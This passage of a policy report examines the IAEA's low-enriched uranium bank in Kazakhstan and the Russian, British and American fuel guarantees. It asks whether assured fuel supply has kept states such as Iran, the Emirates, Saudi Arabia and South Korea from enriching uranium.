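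Kazakhstan was the only state to offer a site. Negotiating the host agreement took nearly three and a half years. Rauf, who coordinated the agency's work on the bank until 2012, blames both sides' inexperience and the IAEA's demands. The two parties signed in August 2015, and the storage building opened two years later.

In 2018 the IAEA signed purchase contracts with two companies, Orano of France and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national uranium company. Rauf had argued that buying directly from governments would be safer because buying from commercial sellers risked corruption, unsettled claims and conditions attached to the material. Orano's 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019, which counts as the bank's opening date. Kazatomprom's 28 cylinders, filled with Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant, followed on 10 December. Donors had pledged $150 million in all, which the agency expected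 to cover set-up and running costs until 2036.

### Following one request

Suppose a country has a single 1,000-megawatt reactor and buys its enriched uranium from one foreign company, whose government then revokes the export licence. The reactor keeps running for now, but its next load of fuel will not arrive.

Under the IAEA's published criteria, a state can get LEU from the bank only if "exceptional circumstances" have disrupted the supply to a power plant and the state cannot obtain LEU on the commercial market, from another government or by any other such means. The criteria do not specify how many refusals would prove that the state has no other source. Because several companies sell enrichment, a state would find this hard to prove unless those companies' governments acted together or a war closed the transport routes.

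The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. The IAEA must have concluded in its latest annual safeguards report that the country diverted no declared material, and its Board must not be considering any safeguards issue that concerns the country. This last condition can exclude a country that is only suspected of a violation. Iran would have failed it throughout the years it waited for Bushehr's fuel.

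The Director General then decides whether the request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed, but does not need a vote. In *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, edited by Yudin (2011), Anton Khlopkov explains that the Russian scheme has the same rule because the Board may include the governments that stopped the deliveries, and they could try to block the replacement. The safeguards condition still gives the Board some power to block a request, since it can make a state ineligible by taking up an issue about it. In *From Theory to Reality*, Harvey considers this risk acceptable because a majority of the 35 members could reject a spurious accusation.

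States that export uranium often keep the right to approve any later transfer, and some suggested keeping that right over uranium sold to the bank. The IAEA's secretariat objected, because a government could then have blocked a delivery to a customer it had itself cut off. The model supply agreement still makes the uranium subject to the IAEA's obligations to the states it came from. Rauf cites an internal note from 2012 in which the secretariat interpreted such obligations narrowly, so that they could not stop a delivery to an eligible state, but nobody has tested that interpretation.

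Once it has approval, the country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. That cost could be high if the trouble has affected the whole market.

Delivery is slow. The host agreement requires the IAEA to give Kazakhstan a list of any property it intends to export at least 90 days ahead, so the cylinders would probably stay at Ulba for three months. They would then travel by train through Russia or China to reach the sea, since Kazakhstan is landlocked. Both countries have signed transit agreements with the IAEA. Orano's shipment to the bank took more than four weeks.

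Rauf argued that the customer must take ownership of the uranium at Ulba, so that the IAEA would not be liable for an accident in transit. But he described the Russian transit agreement as protecting uranium that the IAEA owns. It is unclear whether the agreement would also protect uranium that already belonged to a customer in dispute with Russia.

The country would still not have fuel until a fabrication plant made the hexafluoride into assemblies designed for its reactor. Few companies can do this, and none has to accept the order, as the Azerbaijani news agency Trend pointed out after the Board's vote. Rosatom owned the specifications for Bushehr's assemblies, so Iran would have depended on Rosatom even with uranium from a bank.

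Some critics therefore wanted a reserve of finished fuel. According to NTI's account, this is impractical because reactors use too many types of fuel, whereas LEU suits most of them. Rauf adds that enrichment, unlike fabrication, is a proliferation risk. This is a good reason to begin with enriched uranium if the aim is to discourage enrichment, but a customer mainly worried about keeping its reactor running also needs a guarantee of fabrication.

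The customer may use the uranium only to make fuel for the power plant whose supply failed. It may not enrich the uranium further, or pass it to anyone else, unless the IAEA agrees. The customer may store or reprocess the plutonium that forms in the reactor only on conditions, and in facilities, agreed with the agency. The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council. However, Rauf's list of conditions includes no obligation to send the spent fuel away, so a customer of the bank keeps it, whereas a customer under a Russian lease is supposed to return it.

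### No promise to give up enrichment

A state can qualify for the bank's uranium without giving up its right to build or expand its own fuel plants, including enrichment plants. The Board voted on these terms in December 2010 in GOV/2010/67, which Horner quotes. The secretariat had given members the same assurance in January 2010. A recipient may build centrifuges at home, provided it does not use them to enrich the bank's uranium further.

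The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 (text reproduced by OpenJurist) instructed the president to seek fuel guarantees only for states that would build no new enrichment or reprocessing plants. According to Khlopkov, a reserve proposed by the United States in 2005 and a joint plan by six supplier states in 2006 also restricted what participants could do at home. Potential customers objected, and the supporters of the IAEA's bank dropped the condition.

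So the bank offers reassurance even to states that want their own centrifuges. A compute reserve on the same terms would be open to a state that was also buying its own chips. Harvey defends these terms, arguing that the bank exists to let states rely on the market and that stricter terms would have antagonised the states it was supposed to attract. The lenient terms explain how the plan got through the Board, but they also mean that supporters must rely on customers deciding for themselves that enrichment is not worth the expense.

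Under the bank's rules, a state whose own plants could make enough fuel would have difficulty showing that it had no other source. The bank is therefore most useful to states without large enrichment plants, although it does not require them to forgo building such plants.

### The Russian, British and American guarantees

In 2007 the IAEA's Director General described three levels of protection for fuel supply. The first was the ordinary market. The second was a commitment by other suppliers, backed by their governments, to step in if politics interrupted the market. The third was a reserve under IAEA control, to be used only if those commitments also failed. The British scheme belongs to the second level, and Russia's scheme and the bank in Kazakhstan belong to the third.

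Russia's reserve is at Angarsk in Siberia, on the site of an existing enrichment plant, and has been full since late 2010. It holds 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, at least a third of it enriched to 4.95 per cent. Rosatom's head described the planned reserve as two full loads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. The IAEA counts its own 90 tonnes as one load, so they evidently use different measures. Russia pays for storage and inspections, and delivers the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. Ownership passes there to the IAEA and almost immediately to the customer, which pays the average market price for the month before the request.

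A state can apply to the Angarsk reserve if its supply has failed for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. The claim succeeds if the evidence supports it at first sight and there is "no clear information to the contrary". This test could be hard to apply in a case like the delays at Bushehr, which Russian officials attributed to overdue payments and Iranian officials to Western pressure. A Director General would have had evidence for both explanations.

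Once the Director General has approved a request, neither the Board nor Russia votes on it, and Russia has promised to issue any licences the delivery needs. But Russia owns the uranium and stores it in its own facility, so the IAEA could not collect it if Russia broke that promise. The reserve should therefore reassure customers of American or European suppliers more than customers of Rosatom.

Under the British scheme, called the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, a supplier government promises, in an agreement with the customer state and the IAEA, not to interrupt an existing enrichment contract. The scheme holds no uranium, and one of its attractions is that it costs almost nothing. The Board approved it in March 2011 by 26 votes to none, with eight abstentions, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011).

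The model text in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) leaves the supplier considerable latitude. The government makes its promise only "so far as it is able". It may suspend the export licence where its international obligations or its published licensing standards, which include domestic law, require this. A parliament could therefore presumably create a permitted reason to stop deliveries by passing new sanctions. The licence also lapses while the Director General cannot confirm that the customer meets the safeguards conditions. If the licence is suspended, the supplier may demand the return of the uranium and any plutonium made from it.

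The promise lasts for up to three years, but the customer's duties continue after it expires. If the supplier breaks the promise, no court can punish it. Harvey thinks the promise would still put some pressure on the supplier, because a government that refused fuel to a customer the IAEA had just certified would show that its decision was political. Refusing would embarrass the supplier but still leave the customer without the fuel it had been promised.

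The United States runs its reserve, the American Assured Fuel Supply, by itself. It took effect in August 2011, and the IAEA lists it separately from the schemes its Board has approved. The US government owns the uranium and keeps it as a back-up in case supplies are disrupted. A foreign customer can receive it only under US export law, so Washington decides case by case whether to supply it.

| Scheme | Owner of the uranium | Trigger | Who could stop a delivery |
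|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA LEU Bank, Kazakhstan | IAEA | Exceptional disruption and no other source | The Director General; in practice also Kazakhstan or a transit state that broke its agreement |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia, until St Petersburg | Disruption that is neither technical nor commercial | The Director General; in practice also Russia |
| Nuclear Fuel Assurance (British) | No reserve; the supplier fulfils its existing contract | Political pressure to interrupt that contract | The supplier government, under its published licensing standards |
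| American Assured Fuel Supply | United States | Disrupted supply | The US government |

### The objections of developing states

The states that refused to support the Angarsk plan in 2009 told the Board that the plan could erode their rights under Article IV of the NPT, which protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy. They feared that suppliers would use guaranteed fuel as a reason to deny them enrichment technology. At the treaty's review conference in 2010, the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, rejected attempts to discourage peaceful nuclear work on the grounds of its "alleged 'sensitivity'". Yudin also describes suspicions that suppliers wanted to form a cartel, and that the schemes would add to the discrimination in a treaty that already divides states into those with nuclear weapons and those without. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences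 observed that every proposal for multinational fuel facilities had come from supplier states, which added to the distrust.

The supporters responded mainly by writing the disputed right into the documents. The Board's 2009 resolution on Angarsk states that Article IV rights "will in no way be affected", and the 2010 document expressly includes the right to build or expand fuel plants. The supporters also made participation voluntary and kept the reserves too small to disturb the market.

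The secretariat and Corey Hinderstein of NTI both defended calling enrichment and reprocessing "sensitive". The secretariat reminded members that the Board itself had used that label when setting rules for technical aid. Hinderstein argued that one government may acquire the technology for innocent reasons and a later one may misuse it, and that each additional owner makes another export more likely.

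*Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel*, from Henry Sokolski's Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, argues that the treaty's negotiators never agreed on such a right, and that some countries tried and failed to have the "entire fuel cycle" recognised. Whatever its historical merits, this argument was of little use to the bank's supporters, who had won over doubtful governments by affirming that right.

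Critics also resisted extra conditions, with considerable success. Britain's original plan would have required customers to accept the Additional Protocol, but the version the Board approved does not. Harvey suggests this was partly because countries such as Egypt were reluctant and partly because neither of the two fuel banks had such a condition.

Harvey considers the remaining terms very basic standards, while Rauf calls the bank's conditions stricter than any national export controls. Harvey is looking at what a state must have promised before it applies, which is little beyond ordinary safeguards. Rauf is looking at the detailed controls the state accepts, once the uranium arrives, on that uranium and on everything made from it.

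Iran had a different complaint. Its delegate to the IAEA called the bank "a new problem" that created political tensions, according to Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*, which took this as a reference to Iran's exclusion. Iran had an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint has some substance, because a state under suspicion is more likely than most to lose its supplier for political reasons. Supporters can answer that the reserves were never meant to protect states from the consequences of breaking non-proliferation commitments. This answer is fair where the IAEA has found a violation, but weaker where the Board is still considering the matter.

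### Interpreting an unused reserve

The Ulba plant said nobody had requested the bank's uranium since it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, and no later request is known. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* describes how Kazakhstan was mentioned in 2026 as a possible custodian of Iran's uranium stockpile under a proposed agreement between Tehran and Washington. Holding that stockpile would mean taking uranium from a state under suspicion, which is a different task from supplying a state that has been cut off.

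The bank's designers expected few or no customers. "No one loses if the LEU is not used," said Laura Holgate, who worked on the proposal at NTI. Arguably, a visible reserve should also make a cut-off less tempting even if no one draws on it, because a government gains leverage from stopping deliveries only if the customer cannot replace them.

No government is known to have planned a fuel cut-off and then abandoned it because of a fuel bank. The IAEA's reserve is small, so it would weaken a threat only against a country with very few reactors. A supplier that provides both the uranium and the fuel assemblies would also keep much of its leverage. The best-known political cut-offs came decades before the bank opened, so they are not evidence of whether it can prevent one.

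More likely, nobody has needed the bank. Rauf reports that the world's enrichment capacity exceeded demand in 2015, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes customer states' limited interest partly to a market that had been working reliably. A country that loses one supplier can usually look for another while its reactor is still running, and the bank's rules require this. Some of the states most exposed to political pressure cannot apply. We would therefore expect few requests whether or not the reserve deterred anyone, and six years is a short time in which to judge a reserve meant to be used rarely.

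The bank is fairly cheap to maintain while idle. LEU does not deteriorate in storage, so the main technical task is recertifying the cylinders for transport. A reserve of AI chips, by contrast, would be out of date within a few years.

Neither explanation shows whether the bank has discouraged enrichment, which was NTI's reason for proposing it. Harvey expected it to reduce the fear of a cut-off among states that only wanted electricity, but to have no influence on a state that wanted centrifuges for prestige or as a step towards a weapon. A government that decided against centrifuges because of the bank would probably keep buying fuel on the market and never apply to the IAEA, so evidence of that effect has to come from countries' decisions about enrichment.

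## Whether assured fuel has kept states from enriching

The case for fuel guarantees rests on the claim that a state that can rely on foreign fuel has no reason to enrich uranium itself. This is true only if the state finds fuel cheaper to buy than to make, expects deliveries to continue, and wants enrichment only for fuel. Buying is nearly always cheaper. But suppliers have given customers good reasons to distrust them, and no fuel contract can satisfy a government that wants centrifuges for prestige, bargaining or the option of building a bomb.

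### Buying fuel or making it

Enrichment makes up only "a percent or so" of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Thinking Big on Uranium and Iran*. A state with a few reactors would therefore save little by building its own enrichment plant. *More than We Need* (Macdonald, 2021) described a world with more enrichment capacity than it could use. The paper's summary names Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey as states that might build plants anyway, and says they would have "no legitimate economic reason" to do so.

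The market has tightened since. In *Western reliance on Russian fuel a dangerous game*, Third Way reported that long-term prices were at their highest since September 2012 and expected them to settle only around 2030, after Western companies had added capacity. Russia has 46 per cent of the world's enrichment, according to Emil Avdaliani, a scholar of international relations. Even at these prices, enrichment is a small part of a power station's costs, but dependence on so few sellers gives a government a more respectable reason to want its own enrichment plant.

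Small enrichment plants attract suspicion because they are hard to justify commercially. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 20 tonnes of enriched uranium a year. Producing that much at 4 per cent enrichment takes roughly 107,000 units of separative work. Producing 25 kilograms at 90 per cent, about enough for a bomb, takes around 4,800. A plant that could fuel a single reactor could therefore produce material for about twenty bombs a year. A plant one-twentieth the size would be almost useless for electricity but could still produce enough for one bomb a year.

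### Suppliers that failed their customers

Until the mid-1970s, most reactor operators outside the communist countries bought their enrichment from the US government. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new contracts because orders had filled the capacity of its three plants. It also made some existing foreign contracts conditional. The decision showed customers that their main supplier could run out of capacity, even though it wasn't aimed at any of them.

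Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany the following year for reactors and for enrichment and reprocessing technology. It cited distrust of American supply among its reasons, but political scientists commonly count Brazil among the states that later pursued a bomb. The closure also brought business to the European enrichment companies Urenco and Eurodif, which already existed by 1974. A reserve like Russia's at Angarsk would probably not have helped the stranded customers, because it does not cover commercial supply failures.

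India lost its assured supply of American fuel for political reasons. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply enriched fuel for the Tarapur power station, near Bombay, for thirty years. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied. Congress then passed the 1978 Non-Proliferation Act, which required customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and India refused. President Carter approved further shipments in 1980 over strong opposition in Congress, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply.

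Indian officials saw a supplier rewriting a contract after signing it, while American legislators saw a customer that had tested a bomb and still expected fuel. Both descriptions are accurate, and other customers could draw either lesson. Tarapur kept running, first on French fuel and later on Chinese and Russian fuel. India did not build a commercial enrichment industry in response. It relied mostly on reactors that use natural uranium, and the centrifuge plant it later built was mainly for submarine fuel.

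Iran's grievance concerns its stake in Eurodif. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion for the company's plant in France and acquired an indirect stake of about 10 per cent, with a right to the same share of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government abandoned the Shah's nuclear plans and stopped its payments. It later asked for the uranium, but France maintained that the contract had lapsed. A settlement in 1991 returned the loan with interest. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium.

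Iran broke off the arrangement first, though its officials tend not to mention this. Even so, the case weakens the argument for part-ownership of a plant abroad, because Iran's share gave it only a legal claim to uranium that France held. A state that paid for a share in a foreign data centre would be in the same position if it fell out with the host government.

Distrust of a fuel supplier doesn't always lead a state to enrich. The Stimson Center's *Disruption and the Nuclear Industry* counts eleven countries outside Russia that were operating Russian or Soviet-designed reactors of Bushehr's general type in 2023. Five of them, Ukraine and four members of the European Union, had good reason to distrust Russia, but they could find other fuel suppliers and were switching to them. None of the five has an enrichment plant.

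### When dependence restrained the customer

The United States' power to stop fuel deliveries alarmed India, but it also helped the United States keep friendly states from building weapons. The political scientist Nicholas Miller describes several cases in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He starts from the idea that a country with a nuclear power industry has more to lose from sanctions, because they can cut off its fuel.

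Sweden started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. But by 1963, officials had concluded that reactors using American enriched uranium would be cheaper than the heavy-water design they had planned. The new reactors would produce plutonium less suited to bombs and would come under US inspection. Washington kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage such choices. Sweden is the clearest example of cheap fuel changing a country's plans, though Miller notes that it had other reasons to give up the weapons option.

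Taiwan had begun a weapons programme before it began building power reactors. At a meeting in 1977, most of its officials said they had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon generate half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar American threat, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless Seoul gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Both also feared losing American military protection, so the fuel threat was only part of the pressure.

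These successes count against making fuel guarantees unconditional. Taiwan gave way because its fuel supply was not assured. The American threat to cut off fuel would have been weaker if an independent reserve had promised to replace it whatever Taiwan did. The existing guarantees mostly avoid this problem because they cover only states that meet safeguards conditions.

### Iran's enrichment after the fuel arrived

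Iran was the most direct test of whether assured fuel keeps states from enriching. When the first fuel reached Bushehr in December 2007, Russia's Foreign Ministry said the delivery created "entirely new conditions" and that Iran would not need its own enrichment facility "in the mid-term", World Nuclear News reported. The ministry hoped Iran would suspend enrichment.

Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, answered that Iran was building a second power station of its own design, a 360-megawatt plant at Darkhovin, and that the enrichment plant at Natanz would have to fuel it. Natanz had 3,000 centrifuges, enough by his account for only 100 megawatts, and he wanted 50,000. The argument was coherent, since a Russian contract for one reactor does not cover another. But Iran has still not completed Darkhovin, and even on Aghazadeh's figures Natanz was far too small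 to fuel Bushehr.

Fuel supply did affect Iran's enrichment in one case, which involved a much smaller reactor. The United States had supplied Tehran with a research reactor, which began operating in 1967. It makes medical isotopes and now uses uranium enriched to 20 per cent. In 2009, with the fuel running low, Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy more. The United States, Russia and France proposed that Iran first send abroad about 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium, which Russia would enrich further and France would make into fuel. Iran wanted to exchange the uranium for the fuel simultaneously and on its own territory, and the talks failed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent itself.

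Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader until 2026, later cited this episode as proof that the United States was unreliable, according to Tehran Times' *Leader*. The United States had wanted Iran to send most of its uranium abroad before receiving any fuel, which required trust that Iran's government largely lacked. Prompt delivery without that condition might have removed Iran's justification for enriching to 20 per cent, but it would not have ended enrichment at Natanz, which had begun years earlier.

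The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67 per cent. In return, Iran mainly received relief from sanctions, and Miller attributes its willingness to negotiate to economic pressure that went far beyond nuclear trade. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying with it. Iran raised enrichment to 60 per cent in April 2021. By 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked its nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level, according to IAEA figures reproduced in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026).

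Iran does not need this stock for electricity. Bushehr uses fuel enriched to below 5 per cent, and the Tehran research reactor uses 20 per cent. Uranium at 60 per cent is about 98 per cent of the way to weapons grade, by the same calculation that puts reactor-grade uranium two-thirds of the way there, and Iran's stock would be enough for roughly ten bombs. That does not prove that Iran had decided to build one. Davenport, of the Arms Control Association, cites US intelligence assessments that it had not, and the head of the IAEA said in March 2026 that his agency saw no "structured nuclear weapons program". A government can want the ability to build a bomb quickly, as a deterrent or as something to trade, and fuel deliveries do not provide that ability.

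### Fuel offers in the talks of 2025 and 2026

On 31 May 2025 Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, gave Iran a proposal built around a regional enrichment consortium. The consortium would supply fuel to countries in the region under IAEA inspection, and its members might include the United States, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Turkey. Iran would build no new enrichment plants, stop developing centrifuges and temporarily limit enrichment to 3 per cent, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The United States would also help Iran obtain new power reactors. *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) described the plan as a bridge to ending enrichment on Iranian soil, with Iran required to stop enriching once it began receiving the benefits.

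The proposal left the location of the consortium's plant unclear, and this became the main point of disagreement. A senior Iranian official quoted in Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) said that a consortium inside Iran might "warrant consideration", but that one based elsewhere was "certainly doomed to fail". Iran International reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman said a consortium could not replace enrichment within Iran. In 2006, Iran had already turned down Russia's offer of a joint enrichment venture on Russian territory.

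Khamenei rejected the American proposal in a speech on 4 June. SpaceWar reported him as saying that a hundred nuclear power plants would be "of no use to us" without enrichment, because Iran would have to ask the United States for fuel and the Americans might set dozens of conditions. He compared this to telling a country with oil that it could not build refineries. Iran Times pointed out that most countries active in the nuclear field have no enrichment capability. Russia, not the United States, supplies the fuel for Iran's only power reactor, and Avdaliani says this undercuts Iran's case for enriching. Israel attacked Iran nine days after the speech, and the United States joined in later that month.

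When talks resumed in February 2026, Iran and the United States gave different accounts of the US position. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the Americans had not asked for zero enrichment and that Iran had not offered to suspend enrichment (Reuters, *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says*, 2026). A senior US official told Axios that Trump's position was zero enrichment, but that Washington would study a proposal for "small, token enrichment" if Iran could prove it harmless (*Trump's Iran options*, 2026).

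In the last round before the war, on 26 February, the Americans demanded that Iran dismantle its three main nuclear sites and hand over its enriched uranium, under terms that would never expire. Iran refused to send the uranium abroad but proposed pausing enrichment for some years or lowering it to 1.5 per cent, according to *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026). Officials told the Arms Control Association that, under Iran's written proposal, enrichment would resume after the pause at up to 20 per cent, to fuel research reactors that Iran planned to build. They said Iran would use up to 30 cascades of advanced centrifuges and would not accumulate enriched gas. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its 60 per cent stock.

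Witkoff told Fox News that the Americans had discussed "ten years of no enrichment, and we would pay for the fuel", according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. In his briefing to reporters, he said that the Americans had offered free fuel for the research reactors if Iran abandoned enrichment, and that Iran had called the offer "an assault on our dignity". He concluded that "all they really wanted to do was enrich".

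Davenport thinks Witkoff should have expected the refusal. Iran regards enrichment as a sovereign right, and the United States had left one agreement and bombed Iran during the previous year's negotiations. There is no sign that Witkoff had worked out how to deliver the fuel. American supply would have required a nuclear cooperation agreement that Congress could block. The fuel would have been free, but price had not been the obstacle, and the offer depended entirely on Iran trusting the United States.

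Iran's refusal is weak evidence about its motives, because a government that feared a cut-off would insist on its own enrichment plant, and so would one that wanted to keep a weapons option. A better test would be to offer Iran many years of finished fuel, stored in the country under IAEA seal, where no supplier could withhold it. No such offer is on record for power reactors, but the case of the Tehran reactor is close to this test. Iran already had seven to eight years' worth of that reactor's fuel in finished assemblies, and it was still asking to enrich to 20 per cent for that reactor and others it had yet to build. Fear of a cut-off does not easily explain that request, although it was an opening bid and Iran might have settled for less.

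The war did not change Iran's stated position on enrichment. In June, its official news agency said any final agreement would have to include Iran's right to enrich uranium and to keep its enriched uranium (AFP, *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*). In late September, a senior Iranian official said the country was showing no flexibility on its nuclear programme (Reuters, *Iran insists on diplomatic solution after Trump rejects peace plan*, 2026).

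### The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea

The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, promised in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard". South Korean companies built four reactors for the country at Barakah. In 2012 the Emirati nuclear company signed contracts with six foreign suppliers for uranium, conversion and enrichment, so no single government could easily stop its deliveries.

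This looks like the fuel model working as intended: the Emirates could buy fuel cheaply from several suppliers and had shown no sign of wanting centrifuges for another purpose. Those same conditions make the case limited evidence that assured fuel keeps states from enriching. The Emirati government had no enrichment plant to give up, and it had announced that it would forgo enrichment in a policy paper in April 2008, before it signed the agreement. It may have wanted reactors and international goodwill, and thought that enrichment would be expensive and would lose it both.

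The Emirati promise also depends partly on what the United States offers the neighbours, because the agreement entitles the Emirates to seek new terms if another state in the Middle East gets a more favourable deal. Customers could conclude from American policy at the time that forgoing sensitive plants would not earn them easier terms. NTI's *US nuclear cooperation nonproliferation reforms or devil you know* contrasts the Emirati terms with the 2008 agreement with India, which needed a special exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. India had tested bombs and kept its sensitive plants, while the Emirates had done neither and accepted stricter terms.

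Saudi Arabia may be the neighbour that gets the better deal. Earlier US administrations could not conclude a cooperation agreement with it, partly because Riyadh insisted on domestic enrichment. By late July 2026 Trump had approved an agreement whose text was not yet public, and there were signs that it would at least leave open Saudi enrichment, according to *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (Mintz and Sharp, 2026). The kingdom has no power reactors, so it has no fuel supply to protect. Its crown prince said in 2018 that it would follow quickly if Iran developed a bomb, a concern that assured fuel does not address.

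South Korea's request is easier to justify commercially. The country has 26 power reactors, enough to use the output of a full-sized enrichment plant, so the usual argument that a domestic plant would be too small does not apply. After Trump met South Korea's president in late October 2025, the White House issued a statement supporting a process that would lead to civil enrichment and reprocessing there. Mintz and Sharp call this a notable departure from past policy. Half a century earlier, Washington had stopped Seoul's weapons programme by threatening to cut off its fuel supply.

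| State | Foreign fuel available | Other reasons to want a sensitive plant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1960s | Cheap US enriched uranium | Interest in a weapons option | Chose reactors that depended on US fuel; built no bomb |
| Taiwan, 1970s | US fuel, under threat of a cut-off | Weapons programme | Gave up the programme |
| Iran, since 2007 | Russian fuel; free US fuel offered in 2026 | Sovereignty, bargaining power, possibly a weapons option | Enriched to 60 per cent |
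| Emirates, since 2009 | Several competing suppliers | None evident | Renounced enrichment |
| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | No power reactors to fuel yet | Rivalry with Iran | Sought to keep the option of enriching |

### What the statistical studies measured

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compared countries using more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

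Miller examined the narrower question of whether power reactors themselves lead to weapons programmes. For every country and year from 1954 to 2000, he checked whether the country started to pursue a bomb in the following year. States with an operating power reactor did so in 0.17 per cent of years, compared with 0.25 per cent for states without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, the rate was higher for states with reactors, at 0.51 per cent compared with 0.20 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level.

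Rich industrial states are more likely to build reactors and also better able to build bombs, so Miller ran nine regression models, most of which adjusted for factors such as wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries. Reactors were associated with slightly lower odds of pursuing weapons in seven of the models, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. In one model that adjusted for wealth and industry, a reactor in operation or under construction was associated with 40 per cent higher odds, whereas industrial capacity was associated with odds about seven times as high.

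These percentages imply that only about 15 weapons programmes began in the whole period, of which one began in a state with an operating reactor and four in states that had a reactor operating or under construction. One of those four was Iran, whose reactor project was at a standstill when its weapons programme started. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. They are good evidence against a very large effect of power reactors, but they could easily miss a moderate one.

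Among states that pursued nuclear weapons, having a nuclear energy programme made little difference to whether they succeeded. Four of the nine with energy programmes acquired a bomb, as did three of the eight without. The states with energy programmes did attract more attention. US intelligence underestimated their progress in about 15 per cent of the assessments Miller examined, compared with 52 per cent for states without them. States with energy programmes also faced US sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which they pursued weapons, compared with 9 per cent for the rest.

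The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Such a state could gain expertise without depending on foreign fuel for its electricity. A state with large reactors also gains expertise, but it has more to lose if its supply is cut off, and foreign intelligence agencies have more to watch. Miller thinks this is why the effect Fuhrmann found for cooperation in general does not appear for reactors.

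Neither study, however, shows whether fuel guarantees keep states from enriching. Both measured weapons programmes rather than decisions to enrich, and neither compared states with assured fuel to states without it. Miller mentions 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, 15 of which had nuclear energy programmes. Dependence on foreign suppliers may have helped to stop those 15 from building bombs, but it evidently did not stop all of them from acquiring sensitive technology.

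Selection is a more serious problem. States that accept foreign fuel may never have wanted a bomb, in which case the policy would wrongly get credit for their restraint. Miller adjusts for rivalries and alliances, which helps, but he cannot measure what a government privately intends, and nobody can assign fuel contracts to countries at random. The histories of Sweden and Taiwan are more informative, because officials in both countries who had considered weapons are on record discussing their dependence on American supplies. But both countries were friendly with the United States, and Miller himself calls such states easy cases for his argument.

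### Meeting demand without spreading centrifuges

Mintz and Sharp see a contradiction in current American policy. The Trump administration went to war partly to end enrichment in Iran but has shown tolerance for it in South Korea and Saudi Arabia. They also worry that negotiators will make concessions on enrichment as they hurry to meet a May 2025 presidential order, which calls for at least 19 new nuclear cooperation agreements by the end of 2028, in addition to the 26 in force. Sharp directed Iran nuclear issues on President Biden's National Security Council staff.

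One proposal is to combine nuclear exports with "creative fuel-sharing alternatives and tougher international safeguards", according to a summary that Marlin (2026) posted on a nuclear industry forum. The alternatives under discussion include fuel guarantees and wider economic incentives for states that do not build their own enrichment plants. The aim is for plants in fewer countries to meet a demand for enrichment that is expected to grow.

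The approach has a reasonable chance of working for a state like South Korea. Its state utility already owns a small share of the French plant that replaced Eurodif's, and a larger share or a long-term right to part of the output could meet a real need for fuel. Seoul would have to believe that France or the United States would honour the arrangement during a dispute, as Eurodif did not for Iran. Saudi Arabia would be much harder to persuade as long as its interest in enrichment follows from Iran's.

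Miller advises Washington not to make the bargain stricter by demanding a public renunciation like the Emirati one, because customers can buy from Russia, which does not ask for it, and the United States then loses its influence over them. He prefers quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. The experience of Taiwan and South Korea supports his view, but both depended heavily on the United States for their security, and a Saudi government with several possible reactor suppliers would have more room to refuse.

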